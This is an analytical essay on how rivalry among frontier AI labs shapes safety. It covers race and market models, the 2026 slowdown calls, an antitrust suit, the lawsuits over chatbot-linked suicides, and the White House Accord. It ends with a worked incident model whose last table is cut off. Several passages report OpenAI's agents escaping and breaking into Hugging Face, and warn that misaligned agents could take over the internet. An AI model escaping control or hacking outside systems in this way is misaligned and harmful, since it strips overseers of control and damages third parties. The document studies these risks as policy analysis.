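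Experiments with paid volunteers can show that people will match an opponent's risk-taking even without shareholders, large fortunes at stake or a long rivalry, but not how strongly a company would respond. A lab has lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect, and its executives can talk to their rivals. A disaster at a lab could also hurt people who never agreed to take part.

Participants also knew what their opponents had chosen, whereas a lab can see a rival's release date but usually not how long the rival spent on testing. If labs behave like the participants, they will match one another's speed more readily than one another's caution, because speed is easier to see. OpenAI and Anthropic have already written responses to rivals' conduct into their safety frameworks.

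### Competition among customers

In most industries, companies also compete by offering safer products. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can reduce such errors with extra safety training, and the provider can improve the underlying model for all of them.

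Competition gives each agency an extra reason to invest, because a safer chatbot lowers its costs and wins customers from its rivals. Those gains come partly at the rivals' expense, so the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The benefit an agency sees from cutting its own costs, divided by the benefit to the whole industry, is

(2 + γ × (m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

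where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With γ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 for two agencies and 2.33 for five. If errors fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, two agencies reach a safety level 15 per cent above the one that maximises industry profit, and five reach a level 53 per cent above it.

More competitors don't necessarily produce a safer chatbot, because competition also reduces each agency's sales and so the money it can save by avoiding errors. In the same example, each agency reaches a safety level about 17 per cent lower when there are five agencies than when there are two.

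The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it earns money from safety only through the fees it negotiates, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose the provider captures half the benefit, and its data is only moderately useful for the agencies' tasks (a transfer parameter of 0.5). If the agencies also train the model themselves and pay by subscription, the provider collects only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. It invests more when it serves more agencies, because one improvement helps them all. But if the agencies pay by the amount of text processed, closer competition between them reduces the provider's investment.

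Tsoy's result is therefore encouraging about the firms that buy AI, but much less so about the lab that sells it. The main model has only one provider, so it can't show how rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic affects buyers or sellers. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | What a competitor gains by winning | Who pays when safety fails |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Control of the first powerful AI | Everyone |
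| Han and colleagues | A prize worth far more than ordinary sales | The lab that took the risk |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Commercial leadership | All the labs |
| Tsoy | A larger share of ordinary sales | The firm that used the model |

Making risk-takers bear the losses from their own failures isn't enough to prevent a dangerous race, because they already bear them in Han and colleagues' model and a race can still develop. The size of the prize also matters. A travel agency with a slightly worse chatbot loses a few customers, while a lab that comes second in that model loses nearly everything. Tsoy, by contrast, explicitly assumes that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of the market.

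The models also make different assumptions about the downside of safety work. In the race models, it slows a lab down. In Tsoy's model, it costs money but never makes the product less useful, which is true of only some safety work. Anthropic's customers, for example, complained about refusals from Mythos and Fable because the safeguards made those AI models less useful to them.

Competition probably pushes frontier labs to improve some kinds of safety and neglect others. Customers notice bad legal advice and can switch to another lab, so competition should reduce that sort of error. They are much less likely to notice whether a lab monitors its internal agents, and a loss of control could harm people who aren't the lab's customers. A lab's products could therefore become more reliable in everyday use while the lab takes greater risks with its most capable models.

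Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve less visible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that after a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and the essay gives no figures. The effect is plausible, though, because skilled researchers are scarce and can judge a lab's safety work better than most customers can. Amodei also admits that this works best for a leading company, which speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

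### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A lab that discovers a danger and warns its rivals may fail to persuade them to slow down with it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains why. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

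Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much a lab's suspicion of a rival's warnings can matter. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of serious danger and will act if its estimate reaches 50 per cent. Its rival's warning system detects 90 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is no danger. If the lab trusts its rival, a warning raises its estimate to 69 per cent, and the lab acts. If the lab thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival would have issued the warning regardless, its estimate rises only to 30 per cent, and the lab does not act.

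The lab might also run a rough test of its own, which detects 70 per cent of dangers and has a 30 per cent false-alarm rate. A positive result alone would raise its estimate to 37 per cent. Combined with the doubtful warning, it would raise the estimate to just over 50 per cent. This fits the paper's finding that a warning is most credible when rivals can almost verify the evidence themselves.

According to the paper, fear of losing their place in the race may also make labs require too high a level of risk before acting, so that even convincing evidence doesn't lead to joint action. The paper adds that a lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence to strengthen a warning can make rivals trust all of its evidence less.

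*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of competing labs, assumes that a lab's internal capabilities create risk only after a delay, at the same time as rivals can first observe them. The 2026 escapes at OpenAI involved unreleased models, which suggests that the risk can begin earlier. A lab may therefore need to warn its rivals about a model they have never seen.

Independent investigators can make a warning easier to believe. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research published a report on the incident. Rivals didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agents had done, and OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating its own failure. Amodei later urged every frontier lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

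### The September 2026 calls to slow down

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace of development. Amodei (2026) began *We Must Pace the Frontier* with two reasons to slow down: AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

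Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But Amodei believes that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Training would continue under the plan. Labs would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

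Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how rival CEOs responded to Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, agreed an hour later. Sam Altman followed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. So labs can match one another's caution, at least when one makes a specific public promise. By November, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators.

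Labs can match a rival's decision to admit evaluators more easily than its decision to slow down. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Evaluators could provide that assurance. But if a lab would gain by racing ahead even of a rival it trusted, it would also need to face a penalty for breaking its promise. Martin adds that the stock market rewards speed, and AI shares fell after the announcements.

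Labs outside the agreement would also limit how far its members could slow down. Amodei accepts that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious security risk. On that view, a smaller lead leaves less time for safety work, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make a paid subscription less valuable. They are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade, and want triple damages and a court order.

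The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. If that argument succeeds, other companies will have a reason not to ask whether their safety talks are legal.

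The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to companies asking the government for rules or to a lab slowing down by itself, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In the race models, though, a lab acting alone achieves little. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior lab employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, labs that want to slow down together will need the government to impose or approve a common rule.

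Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers labs several ways to do safety work together. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The answer probably depends on what the labs agree to do. Sharing a method for testing models does customers little harm, but agreeing to delay better products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

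### Shared limits on capability

In November, OpenAI made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on a series of such limits and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

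Labs would need a common measure of capability to coordinate shared safety measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. If a model on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A lower number is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that concern.

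Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) has doubts about using perplexity as a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning after pretraining. A lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning. He still considers perplexity an excellent research tool.

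Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity has risen 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov isn't sure the same is true of frontier labs, but if it were, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a fixed limit (16 to 34 months across that range). The delay could be shorter, because labs facing a limit would also put more effort into other kinds of improvement.

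Even a flawed limit that roughly halved the speed of progress could give safety researchers much of the extra time Amodei wants. However, it could encourage reinforcement learning, the kind of training that is causing concern and that OpenAI paused in August 2026. Publishing each lab's figures may also intensify the race if they show that two labs are nearly level. Labs can't enforce a shared limit without revealing something about their capabilities, but they could reduce this risk by giving the figures to an independent evaluator, who would disclose only whether each lab had stayed within the limit.

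### Who gains from restraint

Critics suspect the leading labs of trying to protect their position. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Law360 reports that the Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

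The charge is plausible, but how much a slowdown helps the leader depends on its design. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of another. If an agreement halves everyone's rate of progress, the second lab will need two years to reach the leader's present position. If the agreement instead caps how far any lab may go, the leader stops at the cap first and the second lab catches up. Under either design, expensive requirements such as permanent teams of evaluators would be hardest on small companies.

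Amodei proposed limits on how fast AI progresses, which would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, proposed limits on how far AI progresses, which would help it catch up. This may be a coincidence, and the effect of either plan would depend on details the labs haven't settled. But the two proposals suggest that rivals who sincerely want to slow down could still disagree over how to do it.

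Some of the evidence fits sincere concern better than self-interest. In an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Musk endorsed the plan although SpaceXAI wasn't leading the race. According to Stan, even the plaintiffs in the antitrust suit don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. But endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

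David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Slowing down alone would be strong evidence that a lab was sincere. But a lab that refused might be just as worried as it claimed, since in a race like the one Han and colleagues describe, slowing down alone would let a rival win.

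## How courts, customers and governments respond to incidents

Courts, customers and governments can change a race between labs by penalizing carelessness through lawsuits, lost sales or rules that bind every lab. Their response forms a balancing loop. A model causes harm, the public learns of it and becomes concerned, the lab suffers a legal or commercial penalty, and its managers change something to avoid another. The response takes time and weakens at each step.

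### How much of the harm becomes a cost

A lab's managers have a financial reason to prevent a harm only to the extent that they expect to pay for it:

expected cost = damages × share of harms traced to the product × share of those that lead to a claim × share of claims that succeed

Suppose a serious harm caused by an AI lab's product would justify $10 million in damages. If people trace 30 per cent of such harms to the product, a fifth of those lead to a lawsuit and half the lawsuits succeed, the lab can expect to pay an average of $300,000 per harm. If it pays two years later and could earn 15 per cent a year on the money in the meantime, the cost today is about $227,000. A manager who considered only legal costs would refuse to spend $1 million to prevent a $10 million harm. To give the lab the full incentive to prevent such harms, courts would have to multiply the damages by about 44.

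*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on who was most vulnerable to 24 AI risks and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study calls this a form of moral hazard, because the people best able to prevent a harm aren't the ones who would suffer it. Lawsuits make developers pay for some of the harm, but as the example shows, it may be a small part.

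### From a death to a product change

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. It isn't a frontier lab, but the lawsuits against it have gone further than those against OpenAI, so they give a better idea of how long courts take to respond to an incident. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of emotional and sexual conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

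| Date | Event | Months since the death |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and Character.AI announces safety updates the same day | 8 |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces more safety features for teenagers | 10 |
| May 2025 | A judge refuses to dismiss Garcia's case | 15 |
| November 2025 | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s takes effect | 21 |
| January 2026 | Garcia and other families agree to settle | 23 |
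| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | 32 |

Garcia learned of her son's relationship with the chatbot only after he died, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. If she hadn't investigated, perhaps nobody outside the company would have connected the death with its product. Other families may never have made such a connection, and there is no way to count them.

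On the day of the lawsuit, Character.AI announced guardrails for children and suicide prevention resources, as ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* reports. It must have been working on them beforehand, perhaps because it expected the lawsuit or perhaps because it had planned them anyway. The company took another 13 months to take the much stronger step of ending open-ended chats for minors. The judge's refusal to dismiss the case about six months before that ban, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, would have made a large payment look more likely. But regulators were also pressing the company by then, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, so the ban can't be attributed to the court case alone.

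Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, was also a defendant and joined the settlement (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The terms are secret, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Other chatbot companies therefore can't learn what a similar death would cost them, though a family may have good reasons to accept secrecy.

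### Was the bankruptcy a deterrent?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's accounts suggest that the operational problems alone would have been enough to bankrupt it. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month, according to figures from 404 Media in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even at that level it would have lost about $4.2 million a month before legal costs.

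*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also told the court that legal costs contributed to its failure, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Executives at other companies could reasonably see this as a reason to control computing costs rather than to protect teenagers. The bankruptcy also came late for a punishment, 11 months after the ban on open-ended chats for minors. The lawsuits are better evidence of deterrence, because changes to the product followed them while millions of people were still using it.

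Bankruptcy also limits how much liability can deter, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 million takes a 10 per cent risk of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, but the owners' expected loss is only $5 million. They would turn down a $20 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent more harm than it cost. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but in December 2026 a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval.

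A frontier lab has much more to lose, so this limit matters less for ordinary lawsuits against it. It would matter in a catastrophe, when the damage could exceed the value of even a very large company.

Bankruptcy gave officials another chance to demand changes. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. The court approved rules for the sale on 4 November, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). When the company announced the auction result, it said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer.

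### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the day the attorneys general wrote to the bankruptcy court, eight states sued OpenAI. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and dozens of private lawsuits were under way.

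The states also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", a phrase from one complaint quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They sued 85 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, whereas Garcia sued eight months after Setzer's death. The states had an easier task because OpenAI had published its own account of the hack, while the evidence in Garcia's case had to be found in her dead child's messages.

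Lawyers could also work faster because they had a template to follow. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states have the same lawyers, that large passages of their complaints are identical, and that many of the claims echo those that states had made against Meta.

Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, about three years after 42 attorneys general joined the litigation in 2023. If the OpenAI cases take as long, they will end in 2029, when the models in the complaints will probably be long out of use.

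A lawsuit can prompt a company to change its product without reducing the harm. In August 2026, after Florida sued but before the other states did, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. According to Fortune, all of the states' allegations may concern events before that release, though the states doubt that the newer version is any safer. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

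### Customers, insurers and investors

Customers can leave the same day, so they can respond faster than courts, but few seem to have left. The attorneys general wrote in October 2026 that Character.AI still had more than 20 million monthly active users, two years after Garcia sued. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about half in the year to September 2026, a period that included the Hugging Face hack and Florida's lawsuit. Both services might have grown faster without their incidents. But most customers have never experienced a serious incident, and the ones who complained to Anthropic about Mythos and Fable wanted weaker safeguards.

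Insurance could give a lab a financial reason to reduce risk before an incident or a trial. If an insurer thought a lab had a 2 per cent chance each year of facing a $1 billion claim, it would charge at least $20 million a year. A lab that halved the risk could save $10 million at its next renewal. But the insurer would have to estimate the risk, which is hard when serious claims are rare and labs replace their models within months. It might instead exclude AI from the policy, which would remove the incentive. Insurance terms are mostly private, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether an incident had changed them.

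Martin noted that AI shares fell after the September 2026 calls for a slowdown. This suggests that investors penalise restraint, but it provides little evidence of how they treat incidents.

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November at $83 each. The shares closed 17 per cent higher that day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, but fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price. The incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests had been public for months by then, so buyers had presumably already allowed for them. When the share price swings this much in two weeks, an incident that cut the company's value by 5 per cent would be hard to detect.

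Safety work had its clearest effect on investors in 2026 when Altman postponed OpenAI's share listing because of it. The delay gave OpenAI some extra time before it has to answer to public shareholders.

### Public concern and the White House Accord

Public concern can lead to new rules even if no customer leaves. Martin gives three reasons why more people began to worry about AI in September 2026. The Hugging Face hack had alarmed experts, Anthropic had reported that some users sought help with research that could help build biological weapons, and more people were using AI and talking about it with friends and family. Only the hack was an incident in which a lab lost control of its own agents, so such incidents explain at most part of the concern.

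AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October, found that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. A single poll can't show that an incident changed anyone's mind, but this one suggests that politicians in either party would have support for acting.

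On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies attached no dates to their commitments until a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

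| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
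| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is complying | End of January 2027 |

These duties apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most of the legal pressure on labs, by contrast, depends on an incident. A lawsuit requires a victim, and California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when there is an incident to report. That pressure lapses during quiet periods, when complacency tends to grow. An annual audit could keep a lab's attention from fading as it does in Liu and Triantis's model.

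Standing duties are also the only kind that could prevent a first catastrophe. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The figures are averages of personal judgements and could be badly wrong. But if they are even roughly right, it is a mistake to rely on a feedback loop that corrects course only after the harm has happened.

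A company can meet most of the Accord's deadlines without becoming safer. It can appoint a team, sign a contract with an auditor and announce a timetable before the end of December. Stan points out that the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will also write its own minimum standards, which could erode as NASA's internal standards did, and choose its own auditor. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict of interest when they did safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. An outside auditor is at least independent of the release schedule, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that outsiders can find serious faults when a lab gives them enough access.

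Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the voluntary commitments legal force. But at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### How growth weakens the response

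That preference may partly reflect a reinforcing loop that works against the outside correction. As labs grow, they can spend more on lobbying, and governments come to depend on them for investment, tax revenue and military advantage. Both make governments less willing to impose costs on labs, which helps the labs grow further.

The United States shows clear signs of dependence on AI. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI facilities and equipment could reach 2.5 per cent of US economic output in 2027, and argues that any decision that hurt the labs commercially would probably affect the whole economy. An official who wanted to halt a dangerous training run would also have to consider the risk of a recession. According to Bot Mutiny, the Department of Justice has also supported OpenAI in a copyright case, arguing that training models on copyrighted writing is lawful and essential for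 national security and global dominance.

A fixed penalty also becomes a smaller share of a lab's value as the lab grows, and slow courts increase this effect. On Anthropic's first day of trading, investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion, so a settlement as large as Meta's would have cost it about 1 per cent of its value. If a lab doubled in value every year during a three-year court case, a fixed penalty would be an eighth as large a share of its value at the end as at the start.

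There is also good evidence that governments are willing to act against AI labs. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, even though President Trump's administration prefers cooperation. State officials answer to local voters, and most of their states have less to lose than the federal government if AI investment slows. The federal government has also punished a lab, when Trump issued an order in February against using Anthropic's technology. That dispute wasn't about an incident, but it suggests that the government depends more on the AI industry as a whole than on any one lab.

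Companies also sometimes lobby for stronger rules. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack. After Meta agreed in its settlement to protect children better, it urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI now says it wants state policies that apply to the entire industry. A company that already has to pay for a safeguard gains if its rivals must pay for it too. Lobbying can therefore strengthen or weaken outside correction, depending on which companies are already paying for safeguards. Total lobbying spending would be a poor measure of that correction, because it combines spending for stronger rules with spending for weaker ones.

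### When one lab's incident costs them all

An incident at one company can create costs for others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and six companies have to hire auditors, including Nvidia, which is best known for making chips. Lawsuits can also spread costs. The states' lawyers took claims from the Meta cases and reused them against OpenAI, and they could reuse them again against another chatbot company.

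When an incident at one lab imposes costs on all of them, each lab has a reason to care about its rivals' safety but also to neglect its own. Suppose an incident at any of six labs would lead to new requirements costing each of them $60 million, and one lab could prevent the incident with a $100 million safeguard. The safeguard would save the six labs $360 million in total, but the lab buying it would save only $60 million, so it skips the safeguard. Economists call this free-riding. If a court would also charge the responsible lab $50 million, preventing the incident would save that lab $110 million, and it would buy the safeguard.

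Together, the other five companies stand to lose $300 million, so they could afford to cover the missing $40 million, or they could threaten to exclude the careless lab from shared research. But each would rather leave this to one of the others. An industry body or a government can solve this by making them all contribute.

Companies have called for higher standards across their industry. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* quotes the company's chief executive as hoping that its ban for minors "raises the bar for everybody else". Meta and OpenAI have also called for common rules. However, all three companies were facing lawsuits or had just settled them, and none committed in these statements to monitoring a rival. Free-riding leaves less evidence, because companies don't announce that they are relying on competitors to be careful.

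The balance depends on whether customers and officials can tell which labs are careful. If they can, an incident at a careless lab drives customers to its rivals, and each lab has a reason to protect its own reputation. If they can't, every lab suffers for the worst one's mistakes and gains little by being better. Auditors could help by publishing findings that people can compare. If the companies keep the findings private, all six will be able to say that they have an outside auditor, and the most careful lab will earn no more trust than the least careful.

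## A worked model of two competing labs

A lab can face a rival's launch, a lawsuit and an auditor's report in the same quarter, and their combined effect is hard to work out without calculating it. The small model below does the calculation for a few of the links. Its numbers are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic, so it shows what follows from a set of assumptions but can't forecast what a real lab will do.

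### One lab under pressure

The model has two settings. Release pace, p, starts at 1. The baseline, b, is the share of its resources that the lab would spend on safety if nobody there were worried about incidents, and it starts at 5 per cent. Everything else follows from four equations:

unresolved weaknesses next quarter = M + 10p − 2sM

incidents this quarter: i = 0.02M

concern next quarter = C + ¼ × (i − C)

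safety share: s = b + 0.05C

M is the stock of unresolved weaknesses. Each quarter, releases add ten weaknesses at the starting pace, and staff fix a fraction of the stock equal to twice the safety share. Concern, C, is managers' running impression of how many incidents they have, and it moves 25% of the way toward the true number each quarter.

With 50 weaknesses, the lab has one incident a quarter, concern is 1 and the safety share is 10 per cent. Staff then fix 20 per cent of these weaknesses, or ten. Ten new ones also arrive, so nothing changes.

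Now suppose deployment pressure rises. The lab speeds up releases by half, to p = 1.5, and cuts its baseline to 3 per cent.

| Quarters after the change | Weaknesses | Incidents per quarter | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 50 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 63 | 1.26 | 8.2% |
| 4 | 71 | 1.42 | 8.8% |
| 8 | 76 | 1.53 | 9.9% |
| 12 | 75 | 1.49 | 10.4% |
| Long run | 73 | 1.46 | 10.3% |

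The safety share drops at once, but incidents don't change that quarter, so a manager who reviewed the decision after three months would see more releases, lower costs and no added harm. Incidents peak two years later and then settle 46 per cent above where they started.

By then the lab is spending a slightly larger share of its resources on safety than before the change, but it is still less safe than it was. The extra incidents brought the spending back, because in this model only greater concern can make up for the two points lost from the baseline, and only more incidents can raise concern. A board that watched only the safety share would wrongly conclude that the lab had corrected its mistake.

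Most of the increase in incidents comes from the faster pace. Incidents would have settled at 1.30 a quarter if the lab had sped up without cutting its baseline, and at 1.15 if it had cut the baseline without speeding up. If use of the lab's models grew in line with releases, however, the incident rate would end up 3 per cent lower than at the start.

### Testing policies on the model

Each policy below starts from the lab after the change.

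| Policy | Long-run incidents per quarter | Long-run safety share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 10.3% |
| Spend at least 10% on safety | 1.46 | 10.3% |
| Concern catches up twice as fast | 1.46 | 10.3% |
| Restore the 5% baseline | 1.30 | 11.5% |
| Return to the old release pace | 1.15 | 8.7% |
| Concern raises spending twice as much | 1.08 | 13.8% |
| Spend 15% on safety, always | 1.00 | 15.0% |

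A spending floor of 10 per cent has no long-run effect because the lab's long-run spending is already above that. Over the first two years, however, the floor reduces incidents by about 8 per cent, and the peak is lower (1.48) and comes almost two years later. Faster concern also lowers the peak to 1.48, without changing the final level.

To hold incidents at one a quarter, the lab has to spend 15 per cent on safety from the day it speeds up. That rule would be hard to keep, because a lab with only one incident a quarter would normally spend 8 per cent. For as long as the rule worked, it would seem to managers to require nearly twice the necessary spending. NASA's managers were in a similar position during the 87 shuttle missions between the Challenger and Columbia disasters.

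The lab responds similarly to a better tool. Suppose it is back at its starting point and a new tool raises the fixing rate in the first equation from 2 to 3. At a constant safety share, incidents would fall by a third. But fewer incidents mean less concern, so the safety share drifts down to 8.8 per cent and incidents fall by only 24 per cent. The lab's reaction cancels more than a quarter of the benefit. If the lab also used the tool to justify releasing 50 per cent faster, incidents would return to their starting rate of one a quarter.

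*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that controlling speed can reduce risk more than raising safety spending. In its simulation, three racing labs that each spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring all three to spend 25 per cent lowers that to 53.6 per cent, while a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The paper applies this to the White House Accord and concludes that audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race. Its figures depend heavily on an assumed scenario, but a policy that sets only the safety share still lets each lab decide how quickly it introduces new weaknesses.

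### Adding a rival

Now give the lab an identical rival. Each one adds to its own pace a fraction, c, of any increase in the other's. If something pushes lab A to speed up by 0.3, then

A's total increase = 0.3 + c × B's increase

B's total increase = c × A's increase

Solving the two together gives A an increase of 0.3 ÷ (1 − c²), and B gets c times that.

| Strength of matching, c | A's increase in pace | B's increase in pace | A's incidents | B's incidents |
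|---|---|---|---|---|
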